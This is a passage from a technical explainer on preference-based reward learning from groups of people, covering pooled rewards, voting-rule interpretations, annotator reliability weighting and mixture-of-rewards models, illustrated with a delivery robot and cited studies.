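If half the users have a weight of +2 on speed and the other half have −2, the first half choose the faster clip with probability 0.88 and the second half with probability 0.12. Overall q is 0.5, so the robot learns a pooled weight of 0, as if speed didn't matter, even though every user cares about it.

If 70% of the users have a weight of +2, the share is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.65, and the pooled weight is 0.63. One person with a weight of 0.63 would give the same mix of answers, as would one person with a weight of 2 and a noise level β of about 0.31. On these questions, the robot therefore can't distinguish two groups of users from one user who makes many mistakes.

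The planner searches for the highest reward, so if speed is the only feature, any positive weight leads to top speed, even a seemingly mild one like 0.63. The 30% of users who want a slow robot therefore get one that moves as fast as it can.

### A minority that cares more

If 60% of users have a weight of +2 and 40% have −6, the average weight is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, which favours a slow robot. But users with a weight of −6 choose the faster clip only 0.25% of the time, so q is 0.53. The pooled weight is therefore about +0.12, and the robot speeds up.

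If the minority's weight were −2, the pooled weight would be 0.31. Tripling the minority's weight to −6 would lower the pooled weight only to 0.12. No strength of preference could bring it below 0.11, because someone who already always picks the slower clip can't express a stronger preference through their choices.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of the same problem. A chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on all the users' pooled preferences stops mentioning the grant, which helps most users slightly but hurts the poorer ones a great deal.

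What the robot learns also depends on how much the clips differ. In the table, the 60% and 40% stay the same and only the difference in speed changes.

| Difference in speed (ψ) | Share choosing the faster clip | Pooled weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | −1.14 |
| 0.5 | 46% | −0.34 |
| 1 | 53% | +0.12 |
| 2 | 59% | +0.18 |

On close questions the logistic curve is nearly straight, so a user with three times the weight has a choice probability about three times as far from 50%, and the pooled weight is near the average of −1.2. On easy questions everyone's choice probability is already close to 0% or 100%, so the pooled weight depends mainly on how many users favor each option. The same people can therefore teach the robot to go faster or slower, depending on which clips it shows them.

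The model can't separate β from the length of w, so a weight of −6 might describe someone who hates speed or someone who dislikes it moderately and answers very carefully. The average of −1.2 is therefore a good target only if the weights measure strength of feeling on a common scale.

### A compromise that nobody ranks first

With two features, the pooled reward can be highest for a trajectory that no user likes best. The hurried person has weights of 0.9 on speed and 0.3 on clearance, and the cautious person has the reverse. If each gives half the answers and the questions treat the two features alike, the pooled weights are equal. Suppose the robot has three options.

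| Speed, clearance | Hurried person's reward | Cautious person's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| (3, 3) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| (1, 4) | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The robot picks the middle option. Each person loses 0.3 compared with their favourite, but would lose 1.8 with the other person's favourite. This is a fair compromise if the two share a corridor and the robot can move in only one way. If they use the robot at different times, the loss is small but needless, because the robot could have given each of them 3.9.

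The compromise can also be much worse than the robot's learned reward indicates. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf holds cooked meals, the bottom shelf holds toys, and the middle shelf is for fruit but is so full that other fruit may fall off. Suppose one user wants the top shelf and another wants the bottom, and the robot's only features are shelf height and how quickly it finishes the task. The users' opposite answers about height cancel out, leaving a preference for speed. If the middle shelf is the quickest to reach, the robot puts the banana there and may knock other fruit off.

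Both users might rank that outcome last. The robot misses this because a weight on height makes the middle shelf's reward fall halfway between those of the other two, and because it may never have asked about the middle shelf. In their experiments, Myers and colleagues gave each shelf its own feature and added one for dropped objects, which avoids this mistake. A halfway trajectory is therefore a reasonable compromise when people's preferences change steadily along the features, but a dangerous one when both extremes are acceptable and the middle isn't.

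### Why more answers don't help

Collecting more answers makes the robot more certain of the pooled weight but doesn't bring its estimate closer to any user's actual weight. In the even split, each answer to a question with ψ = 1 contributes p(1 − p) = 0.25 units of statistical information. After n answers, the belief has a standard deviation of about 2/√n, which is 0.2 after 100 answers and 0.02 after 10,000. After 10,000 answers, the robot is 95% sure that the weight lies between −0.04 and +0.04, even though every user's weight is either +2 or −2.

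Bayes' rule is working correctly here. With more data, the belief settles on the single w that best explains the answers, but it cannot represent the possibility that there are two values of w. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the same distinction between uncertainty from limited data, which shrinks as answers arrive, and uncertainty from what they call hidden context, which remains even with infinite data. Hidden context is anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who gave them.

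The robot can also be overconfident about the wider population. Suppose half of all users want a fast robot and half a slow one, with weights of +2 and −2, and ten of them answer 150 questions each. About a third of such groups will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly. In a 7 to 3 group with a fast majority, the robot estimates a weight of 0.63 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, while the right pooled value for the population is 0. It treats the 1,500 answers as independent evidence about the population, although they came from just ten people. Recruiting more people would help, but asking the same ten more questions would not.

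### How disagreement misleads the next batch

The robot uses its belief to choose questions, so a mistaken belief also affects what it asks. After 100 evenly split answers, it expects any user to be nearly indifferent between the fast clip and the slow one, so it estimates that asking again would gain only about 0.007 bits of information. If the robot instead modeled each user as either a +2 or a −2, asking a new user the same question would gain 0.47 bits, because the answer would help to show which kind of user is answering. So the robot stops asking about speed, the feature that matters most to these people, and asks about something else.

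If a rule chooses questions only by how unpredictable their answers are, the robot can keep filling its batches with questions about the same dispute, because users' answers to a disputed question stay split near 50/50 however often the robot asks it.

Selecting questions by information gain also tends to pair clips that are far apart while the robot is still unsure of the direction of a preference. In the 60/40 example, the answers to those questions amount to a count of the users on each side, so the robot would learn to speed up.

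When people answer a batch in parallel, the robot can learn a combination of preferences that none of them holds. If each of ten people gets a different question, the robot may ask one person about speed and another about which side to pass on. Suppose the first wants it to go fast and the second wants it to pass on the left. The robot then raises its estimate that the user wants both, even if the first person prefers the right and the second prefers it slow, and it chooses the next batch to refine that estimate. Assigning questions at random makes such mixtures average out over many rounds, but they may not average out in a session of five or six.

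### One reward against two

Myers and colleagues tested what happens when a one-reward model learns from two users. They simulated 100 pairs of users, randomly drawing each user's weights and share of the answers. Each pair answered 15 random queries, ranking six trajectories from best to worst in each. One model fitted a single reward to all the rankings. The other fitted a mixture of two rewards, without data on which user gave each ranking.

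Error was the squared distance between the learned and true weights, summed over both users. The two-reward model's error fell with more rankings. The one-reward model's average error rose unsteadily, mostly because of some pairs of users whose weights were very far apart. Its median error stayed roughly flat, so by this measure it learned almost nothing from 15 rankings for a typical pair.

The test puts the one-reward model at a disadvantage because no single vector can be close to two distant ones. Its best possible estimate is the midpoint between the two users' vectors, which still leaves an error of half the squared distance between them. But with weights drawn this way, guessing zero for everything would give about twice that error on average, so the one-reward model had room to improve on that guess. The test also favours the two-reward model because the simulated answers came from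 exactly the kind of mixture it assumed.

In a second simulation, the researchers used a fairer measure and compared models by how well they predicted new rankings. This time they simulated the answers using five reward functions, then fitted models with one, three, five and seven. Only the model with one reward function did significantly worse than the others.

They also made a comparison using rankings from real people. In one task, 24 participants ranked clips of a simulated lunar lander after reading one of two instructions, either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. In the other, 13 pairs of people ranked clips of a real robot shelving the banana. The scores below are average log-likelihoods, where higher is better. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all 720 possible orders of six clips would score −6.58.

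| Task | One reward | Two rewards | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | −8.23 | −5.91 | < 0.001 |
| Banana | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

On the lander task, the single reward predicted people's rankings worse than blind guessing would. The researchers fitted this reward crudely, by adding up the feature vectors of the top-ranked clips and scaling the result to length 1. This ignores the other five places in each ranking, so part of the gap may come from the fitting method. The disagreement was also artificial, because the researchers told people to want opposite things. In the banana task, where people followed their own preferences, the difference could be due to chance.

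### Pooling as a voting rule

If a pooled reward isn't the average of what people want, what is it? Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

Borda count of A = average over all options B of P(A is preferred to B)

For example, suppose 60% of users rank three trajectories A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

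| Trajectory | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled reward ranks B first, although 60% of users prefer A to B. B wins because nobody puts it last, which may well be a good reason to choose it. But the result depends on C, which has no chance of winning. If the set of clips contained only A and B, A would come first. The designer can therefore change which clip ranks first by adding bad clips to the set.

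Users can also change the result. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. This seems a realistic worry in a household of four with one robot.

The theorem assumes unlimited answers about a finite set of options, with every pair equally likely to come up. The reward must be able to give each option any value, with no features tying the options together. The proof also adds a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee a single best fit, though *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the result without it. The robots in the batch papers meet few of these conditions, since they select their questions, ask only a limited number, and use weighted sums of features. The theorem is a much better fit for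 projects that train a large neural network on random pairs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that pooling recovers the ranking by average reward if each person's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option. Disagreement about a robot rarely meets these conditions, because someone who dislikes speed dislikes all the fast trajectories. The researchers proved that no method that sees only anonymous comparisons can always recover the average, even with unlimited data.

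### Weighted sums can overrule everyone

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studied the kind of reward that the batch methods use, a weighted sum of fixed features. It proved that a reward fitted to everyone's pooled preferences can rank B above A even when every person prefers A, which never happens with Borda count.

A version of their counterexample applies to the delivery robot. Let 70% of users have weights (1, 1) on speed and clearance, and let 30% have (−1, 0), so they want a slow robot and don't care about clearance. Nobody makes mistakes when answering. The robot asks about trajectories with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), measured relative to its usual behaviour. The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse, so every pair splits 70 to 30.

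Predicting 70% for all three pairs would fit the pooled answers best, but the model can't do this because the reward gap between the first and third trajectories is the sum of the two smaller gaps. The best fit it can achieve makes the two smaller gaps equal. These gaps are w · (1, 0) and w · (1, 1), so they are equal only if the weight on clearance is zero. The pooled fit is w = (0.58, 0).

The robot considers a trajectory with features (−0.1, 0.2), which is slightly slower than (0, 0) and has more clearance. Both kinds of user prefer it by 0.1, but the robot rates it 0.06 lower than (0, 0). Asking users to compare the two might not fix the problem, because the proof includes such near copies among the questions and the fitted reward still gets them wrong.

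Errors in people's answers can help here, because they show how strongly people prefer one option to the other. If the same users answered according to the logistic model with β = 1, the fit would be about (0.27, 0.45), and the robot would rank this pair correctly.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that the same failure can occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. For weighted sums, they found that if the differences ψ are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length, then under some further assumptions the pooled fit respects unanimous preferences, though it can still go against consistent majorities. A robot that selects its batches for variety may come closer to meeting this condition on ψ than one that takes the highest-scoring questions,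 but nobody seems to have checked. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a different fitting algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard fit.

Adding features has its own drawback. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three equal groups of people who rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward can reproduce this cycle, because the three reward differences around it must add up to zero, while matching the answers would require each difference to be ln 2, or about 0.69.

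If the features don't distinguish two of the options, the model can't represent the cycle, and the robot makes a different error by treating those two as equal. Dong and colleagues proved that the model's excess penalty is the sum of these two kinds of error. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, richer features reduced the error from treating different options as equal but increased the error from conflicting preferences, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. In the throwing task from the batch studies, adding the missing basket feature would have described each participant better, but one reward still would not have suited all ten.

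### The case for pooling anyway

A single delivery robot in a hospital corridor needs one way of moving. Learning a separate reward for each user doesn't determine how it should move, because someone still has to decide how much weight each user's reward gets. Pooling the users' answers sets those weights, badly in some cases, but it doesn't require knowing who gave which answer, and it needs fewer answers than learning each user's reward separately.

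There is also a limit to how badly the pooled reward can do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes it as the reward of a "mythical" user and analyses how much real users lose on average when a system serves this user instead of them. The paper assumes that each person's rewards range from 0 to 1 and that everyone gives logistic answers with the same β. If there are unlimited answers about independently drawn options, and the pooled reward can take any value for each option, then the option with the highest pooled reward is guaranteed at least a fixed share of the best possible average reward.

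| Noise level β | Pooling guarantees at least | With one answer per person, no method can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 92% |
| 5 | 16% | 39% |

The guarantee is weaker for careful people because their answers carry less information about how much they care. At β = 1, pooling is close to the best that any method could guarantee. At β = 5, the guarantee is only 16%, but that is for the worst possible group, and pooling may do far better for an ordinary one.

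A rule called maximal lotteries reaches the higher figures by choosing among the options at random, with probabilities calculated from the pairwise results. It also works with anonymous answers. But people who share a corridor with a robot may not want it to choose at random how it passes them, and predictability has some value of its own.

Neither guarantee for pooling carries over directly to batch learning. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss from pooling can be unlimited if the two options in a pair are not drawn independently, and they leave open whether choosing questions adaptively increases the loss. A designer who expects disagreement and can deploy only one policy might therefore fit the final reward to answers about a separate set of randomly paired clips. Each person in the group should answer the same number of these questions, so that those who answer fastest don't have more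 influence over how the robot moves.

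## Can a robot tell disagreement from mistakes?

When two people give opposite answers to the same question, they may want different things, or one of them may have made a mistake. The two cases look alike when answers are pooled. To separate them, the robot needs a record of who gave each answer, and the designer has to decide how many questions to ask more than one person.

### Splitting questions or repeating them

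Suppose a robot has 150 questions and 15 people to ask. Giving each question to one person covers all the questions with the fewest answers, but it can't reveal whether two people disagree about the same clips. Having everyone answer every question would reveal every disagreement, but it takes 15 times as many answers. The table shows these two plans and two in between, assuming 15 seconds per answer.

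| Plan | Answers in total | Questions that two people have in common | Minutes of answering per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question to one person | 150 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 30 questions to three people each, the rest to one | 210 | fewer than 1 on average | 3.5 |
| 20 questions to everyone, the rest to one person each | 430 | 20 | 7 |
| Every question to everyone | 2,250 | 150 | 37.5 |

If every person answers every query, answering in parallel saves no time, because each person spends as long answering as one person working alone.

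Asking three people each of 30 questions, instead of one, adds only 60 answers and lets the robot compare two people's answers to the same question 90 times. That is enough to estimate the group's overall agreement rate to within about ten percentage points. But 15 people form 105 pairs, so there is fewer than one comparison per pair on average, and the robot can't tell who disagrees with whom.

An agreement rate also needs a baseline. *PrefMoE* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between annotators from the inconsistency of one annotator who labels the same pair of clips differently on two occasions. To measure that inconsistency, the robot has to ask the same person some questions twice. Repeating four questions for each of the 15 people would add 60 answers.

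The earlier estimate, based on de Heuvel and colleagues' study, was that two people with identical preferences would agree 68% of the time. Average agreement would fall to about 49% in a group split almost evenly between opposite preferences, and 90 comparisons would probably be enough to detect the difference. If the group were instead split between the hurried and cautious people from the delivery example, average agreement would be about 62% on evenly spread questions, and 90 comparisons could easily be too few to detect that smaller drop.

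Choosing the shared questions well helps more than adding a few extra ones. If clip A is somewhat faster and clip B somewhat safer, with ψ = (2, −2), two hurried people agree 64% of the time, and a hurried person and a cautious one agree 36%. With a much bigger trade-off, ψ = (6, −6), the figures are 95% and 5%. The logistic model predicts that people rarely make mistakes on such questions, so most conflicting answers reflect real differences. The shared questions should therefore have large trade-offs, unless the clips differ so much that people find them hard to compare.

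### Weighting people by how they agree

Across many questions, mistakes and disagreements form different patterns. Careless people make mistakes on different questions, while people with the same minority preference keep ending up on the same side. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use this pattern to combine answers from a group whose members' reliability is unknown. Their method comes from earlier research on crowdsourcing and has four steps:

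1. Everyone answers every question. The program puts the answers in a table with one row per person and one column per question, writing +1 for clip A and −1 for clip B.
2. For every two people, it computes the covariance of their answers, which is positive if they tend to choose the same clips and negative if they tend to choose opposite ones.
3. It finds the leading eigenvector of the table of covariances. This is a list of weights, one per person, that best captures the main pattern of agreement in the group.
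4. For each question, it multiplies everyone's answer by their weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the group's answer is clip A, and otherwise clip B.

Suppose five people who want the same thing answer 12 questions. Two careful people make no mistakes, and three careless people get four questions wrong each. All three careless people get question 1 wrong, but their other mistakes are on different questions. Everyone chooses clip A six times, so the covariance between two people's answers is the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

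| Two people | Questions on which they agree | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| One careful, one careless | 8 of 12 | 0.33 |
| Both careless | 6 of 12 | 0 |

To find the eigenvector, the program can start by giving everyone a weight of 1 and then update the weights repeatedly. For each person, it multiplies their covariance with each member of the group, including themselves, by that member's current weight. The sum of these products becomes the person's new weight. In the first round, the careful people each get 1 + 1 + 3 × 0.33 = 3, and the careless people each get 2 × 0.33 + 1 = 1.67. After several rounds, the ratio settles at about 2.2 to 1. Scaled so that their squares sum to 1, the weights are 0.62 for each careful person and 0.28 for each careless one.

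On question 1, the majority vote picks the wrong answer by three to two, but the weighted vote picks the right one by about 1.2 to 0.8. The program is not given the correct answers, so it estimates how careful each person is only from who agrees with whom.

This inference assumes that people make mistakes independently. Suppose all five people have a one-in-three chance of error, but two of them sit together and always give the same answer. The covariance between their answers is 1, while the expected covariance between any other two people's answers is only 0.11. Each of the two therefore gets almost four times the weight of anyone else, and together they decide every question.

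### How much the weighting helps

Chhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, most of whom gave the wrong answer 15% to 40% of the time. They cite an earlier study in which real people's error rates ranged from 12% to 37%. The clips showed a simulated walking robot. The researchers drew 100 random groups each of 7, 11 and 15 users.

The weighted vote made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of the groups. The gain in accuracy was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points, and was larger when some members were much more careless than others. The weighted vote was also more accurate than the best single member in nearly all groups.

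The researchers then trained simulated robots on the combined answers from each of two groups of 15. They picked one group because its weighted vote had about four points less error than its majority vote. With this group, the weighted vote led to better behaviour in all three tasks, and in two of them the robot did nearly as well as one trained on error-free answers. With the other group, where the two votes were about equally accurate, the weighting made little difference. Chhan and colleagues think that small gains in accuracy add up because the robot repeatedly learns from new answers. They call the results preliminary, and their averages exclude the two best and two worst of ten runs.

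The study compared two ways of combining 15 people's answers to each question, but did not compare either with asking each person a different question. Someone with a 25% error rate provides about 0.19 bits of information about which of two clips is better. Fifteen such people could provide up to 2.8 bits by answering separate questions, but at most one bit by answering the same one. It is therefore usually better to give people different questions if they all want the same thing, and asking them the same question is mainly useful for checking whether they do.

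### Finding a minority

Chhan and colleagues also tested whether the weights could reveal a group with a different goal. They simulated 15 users who watched a one-legged hopping robot. Eleven preferred clips where it moved forward faster, and four preferred clips where it jumped higher. They trained the robot on an average of the two goals and collected 100 pairs of clips at each of two points in its training.

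After 25,000 training steps, the two groups' weights were clearly separate, with the dividing line near zero. After 100,000 steps, the weights were no longer clearly separate, because by then the robot had learned to run and jump at the same time. Clips that were better for one goal were usually better for the other, so the two groups gave the same answers.

A larger test had 110 users in the majority and 40 in the minority. A standard clustering program grouped people by their weights and determined the number of groups automatically. It found two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000. When the researchers computed a separate weighted vote for each of the two groups, the error rate was about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. A robot could use these votes to learn a separate reward for each group.

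Agreement on one set of clips doesn't show that people share preferences. In a wide, empty hall, the delivery robot can both go fast and keep its distance, so hurried and cautious people may choose the same clips every time. They may disagree once it enters a narrow corridor. To detect disagreement, a designer needs clips in which the robot has to give up one thing to get another.

The weights also can't always tell a careless person from one with unusual preferences. If a porter cares only about which side the robot passes on, and nobody else does, the porter's answers will be unrelated to everyone else's, so the porter will get a weight near zero, just like someone who guesses. Repeating a few questions would distinguish the two, because the porter would give the same answers again.

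Someone whose preferences are the opposite of the majority's gets a negative weight, so the vote counts their answers in reverse. This makes the group's answer reflect what the majority wants more accurately. But the minority would be better off with an ordinary majority vote, where their answers count toward what they prefer.

The method requires that most people share a goal and that everyone answer every question. Chhan and colleagues plan to study groups in which people answer only some of the questions. They also plan to test the method on real people, since all these results come from simulated users.

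### Choosing whom to ask

If everyone wants the same thing but some people answer more carefully than others, a robot can learn faster by choosing whom to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, propose a rule for this. They call the people who answer teachers, and each teacher has their own noise level β. For a given question, the robot picks the teacher with

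β* = argmin E[error of the belief after the answer]

Here argmin means the value of β that makes the expected error smallest, and E averages over all the reward weights the robot considers possible and both answers the teacher might give. Barnett and colleagues measure error either by the squared distance from the true weights or by log loss, which is high when the robot gives the true weights a low probability. With log loss, the rule picks the teacher whose answer has the highest information gain.

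A robot can sometimes learn more from a less careful teacher. Suppose clip A is one unit faster than clip B, so ψ = 1, and the robot considers two values of the weight on speed equally likely. The table shows how much the robot would learn from a careless teacher and a careful one.

| Possible weights on speed | Information from β = 1 (bits) | Information from β = 10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
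| 2 or 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

If the robot doesn't know whether people like speed, it should ask the careful teacher, who will almost certainly give the right answer. If it knows that they like speed but not how much, it will learn almost nothing from the careful teacher, who will choose the faster clip either way. The careless teacher chooses the slower clip 12% of the time if the weight on speed is 2 and 38% of the time if it is 0.5, so the robot can use the frequency of their mistakes to estimate how much speed matters.

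Barnett and colleagues tested the rule in a restaurant recommendation simulation with three reward weights and 21 teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 random questions, the rule led to smaller errors than always asking the most careful teacher or picking one at random. It chose careful teachers at first and less careful ones later, as the robot's uncertainty about the weights fell.

This advantage may largely disappear when the robot can choose its questions too. The logistic model depends only on the product of β, w and ψ, so asking a teacher with β = 10 about a difference of 0.1 gives the same information as asking a teacher with β = 1 about a difference of 1. A robot with a large enough pool of clips can ask careful people about clips that differ less.

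The rule assumes each teacher's β is known and all teachers share one reward. If a careful teacher wants something different from the others, the robot will give more weight to that teacher's answers because the teacher is careful, and learn the wrong reward faster. Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste to future work and note that people may well disagree about restaurants.

### The Hidden Utility Bandit

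*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to a robot that must do its job while it learns. The paper notes that three well-known language-model projects treated their feedback as coming from one teacher, although their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

In a model called the Hidden Utility Bandit, the robot has two kinds of action. It can choose one of several options and see the outcome, but not the outcome's value. Or it can ask a teacher to compare two outcomes, which reduces its total reward. For example, the delivery robot could choose a route and find that it arrives late without passing close to anyone, but it would have to ask a person whether that is better than arriving on time after a near miss.

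Freedman and colleagues' robot knows the possible outcomes, each teacher's β and the cost of asking each teacher. It doesn't know how much each outcome is worth or how often each option leads to it. Like Barnett and colleagues, Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers would give the outcomes the same values. Their robot plans several steps ahead and decides at each step whether asking is worth the cost, whereas Barnett and colleagues' robot considers only the next answer.

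The researchers tested their planning method on a simulated program that recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are most relevant. The method earned more reward than methods that stop asking questions after a fixed number of steps. When the program couldn't choose which professor to ask, it usually failed to find the best conference. However, one professor guessed at random and another did little better, so choosing a professor mainly meant avoiding those two.

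The article suggests that asking the second professor (β = 0.01) can sometimes be more informative than asking the third (β = 50), because the second one's mistakes show how much two values differ. But with values on the scale of this example, a difference of 3 instead of 1 would raise the second professor's accuracy only from 50.25% to 50.75%. Detecting that change would take tens of thousands of answers, and each test had only 1,000 steps.

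Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β when the robot doesn't know it. All teachers answer the same comparison many times, and the robot computes

estimated β = ln[share of better choices / share of worse choices]

If one teacher chooses the better clip 73% of the time and another 95% of the time, the estimates are 1.0 and 2.9, so the second teacher's β is about three times as high. The method gives only ratios unless the robot knows how much better the clip is. In simulations with two teachers, with the more careful teacher's β set to 1, the typical error was about 0.25. An error of that size is small enough to tell a careful teacher from a guesser but too large to compare two fairly careful ones. Real people may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which would make them look more careful than they are.

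### Learning whom to trust

Recent methods estimate reliability and reward together. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, replace β with a trust value α for each person, which can be negative:

P(person k chooses A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α_k (R(A) − R(B)))]

The program starts by giving everyone the same trust value, α, then adjusts these values and the reward together. If a person's answers match the reward learned so far, their α rises. If the answers seem random, α moves towards zero and they have little effect on the reward. If the answers consistently go against the reward, α becomes negative and the program reverses them.

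People don't have to answer the same questions. Everyone's answers train one reward network, so the program can compare a person's answers with what the network predicts from everyone else's. Hosseini and colleagues proved that the answers determine the trust values and the reward, up to a few harmless rescalings and one reversal of sign. The proof doesn't cover their experiments, though, because it requires people to be linked by shared comparisons and the experiments had none.

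The data can't show which of two opposed groups is right, because reversing the signs of the reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted answers the same. The program therefore sides with the larger group. It found the right reward in all 200 runs when three simulated users were reliable and one always favoured the worse clip, but never when only one was reliable and the other three always favoured the worse clip.

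In one simulated task, a robot arm learned from four users to sweep an object into a hole. When one user consistently opposed the others, a robot that trusted everyone equally stayed near zero success. The new method reached about 85%, and a competing method that filters out suspicious answers reached about half that. When the fourth user guessed at random instead, all the methods learned, and the gap was smaller. Consistent opposition therefore harmed the robot that trusted everyone equally much more than random mistakes did.

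Hosseini and colleagues call such opponents adversarial, but the same formula fits someone who honestly wants the opposite. In the earlier example, 70% of users have a weight of +2 on speed and 30% have −2, and pooling their answers gives a weight of 0.63. With signed trust, the robot could learn the majority's weight of 2 and treat the minority's requests for a slower robot as evidence for a faster one. Designers should talk to anyone who gets a negative trust value before letting the robot reverse that person's answers.

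A person can get a low reliability score because they answer carelessly or because their preferences differ from most people's. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates reliability for 227 annotators who compared language-model replies. Most scored close to fully reliable, but some scored much lower under every setting tested. The paper describes the low scorers as noisy, though they may have wanted a different kind of reply.

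One number per person can also be too simple. Daniels-Koch and Freedman, in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), let β depend on the question as well as the person, since someone may judge some situations better than others. A porter might be a good judge of how the robot moves through corridors but not of how it behaves beside a patient's bed. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that estimates this kind of expertise along with the reward, but it assumes nobody consistently opposes the others. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), also estimate rewards and reliability together, but for a fixed list of items, not for new robot movements.

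Many other tests of robustness only add random errors. *TREND* (2025), for example, tests its method with 20%, 30% or 40% of a simulated user's answers reversed at random. Such tests show how well a method handles careless answers, but a method that passes by discarding unusual answers may also discard a minority's preferences.

Real data can look noisy for other reasons. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares people's answers about a simulated robot hand holding a pen with the reward that the benchmark treats as correct. The answers contradicted this reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. The paper calls this noise, but random guesses would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless that dataset is small, the 60% figure suggests that people were judging by a different standard or that the recorded answers were reversed.

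Zhou and Biyik also found that none of their methods learned better from carefully chosen questions than from random ones on the crowd answers that Yuan and colleagues collected. They suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which could explain the result, but so could many mistakes. Without annotator identifiers, we can't tell from the answers which explanation is right.

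## Can a robot learn several rewards from a mixed group?

A robot can learn several sets of reward weights from one group of people, along with how common each set is. Myers and colleagues showed this in small tests in 2021. Their robot doesn't need to know who gave which answer, but people have to rank several clips at a time, because anonymous answers about pairs may not contain enough information to tell the sets apart.

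### A model with several rewards

Myers and colleagues assume the group has M reward functions, each with its own weights w_m. A share α_m of the answers comes from people with reward function m, and the shares add up to 1. The designer chooses M, and the robot has to learn the weights and the shares.

Each answer is a ranking of K clips, which the model treats as a series of choices. The person picks the best of the K clips, then the best of the rest, and so on. For someone with reward function m, the chance of picking clip ξ next is

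P(ξ is next) = exp(R_m(ξ)) / [sum of exp(R_m) over all remaining clips]

This is the Plackett-Luce model, and with two clips it is the same as the logistic model. The probability of a ranking from an unknown member of the group is then a weighted average:

P(ranking) = α_1 P(ranking | w_1) + … + α_M P(ranking | w_M)

In the banana task, suppose 60% of the answers come from people who give the top shelf a reward of 2 and the bottom shelf 1, and the other 40% come from people who give the top shelf 1 and the bottom shelf 2. Both groups give the middle shelf 0.

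Someone who likes the top shelf best picks it first with probability 0.67, then picks the bottom shelf over the middle one with probability 0.73. They therefore give the ranking top, bottom, middle with probability 0.49. Someone who likes the bottom shelf best gives that ranking with probability 0.22. If the robot receives this ranking, there is a 77% chance, by Bayes' rule, that it came from someone who likes the top shelf best. The robot therefore treats the ranking mostly as evidence about the weights of the group that prefers the top shelf, and a little as evidence about the other group's weights.

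In practice the robot has to learn both the rewards and the shares. It keeps one belief over all the weights and shares together, and updates it after each ranking.

### Why anonymous pairs can fail

Imagine three different sets of users who might be answering questions about the shelves.

| Users | How they rank the shelves |
|---|---|
| Set A | Half say top, middle, bottom, and half say bottom, middle, top |
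| Set B | Half say top, bottom, middle, and half say middle, bottom, top |
| Set C | Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses |

In all three sets, people split 50 to 50 on every pair of shelves, so a robot that sees only anonymous pairwise answers can't tell the sets apart, however many answers it collects. With rankings, it could easily distinguish them, because the middle shelf always comes second in set A, the bottom shelf always comes second in set B, and all six orders are equally common in set C. Rankings help because each one links several comparisons to one person, as *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out.

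This example needs two groups of equal size with exactly opposite preferences, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) proved that some pairs of groups are impossible to separate using only pairwise comparisons or only rankings of three. Enough rankings of four can always separate two groups.

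Myers and colleagues gave up on pairs because failure cases exist. A year later, Zhang and colleagues showed that these failures are rare. With at least five items and unlimited answers, anonymous pairs are enough to recover two groups, except in cases that have zero probability if the rewards are drawn at random. Counting unknowns partly explains why the number is five. Two reward functions over n items and one group's share make 2n − 1 unknowns, and the pairs provide n(n − 1)/2 observed percentages. Four items give six percentages for seven unknowns, while five items give ten for nine.

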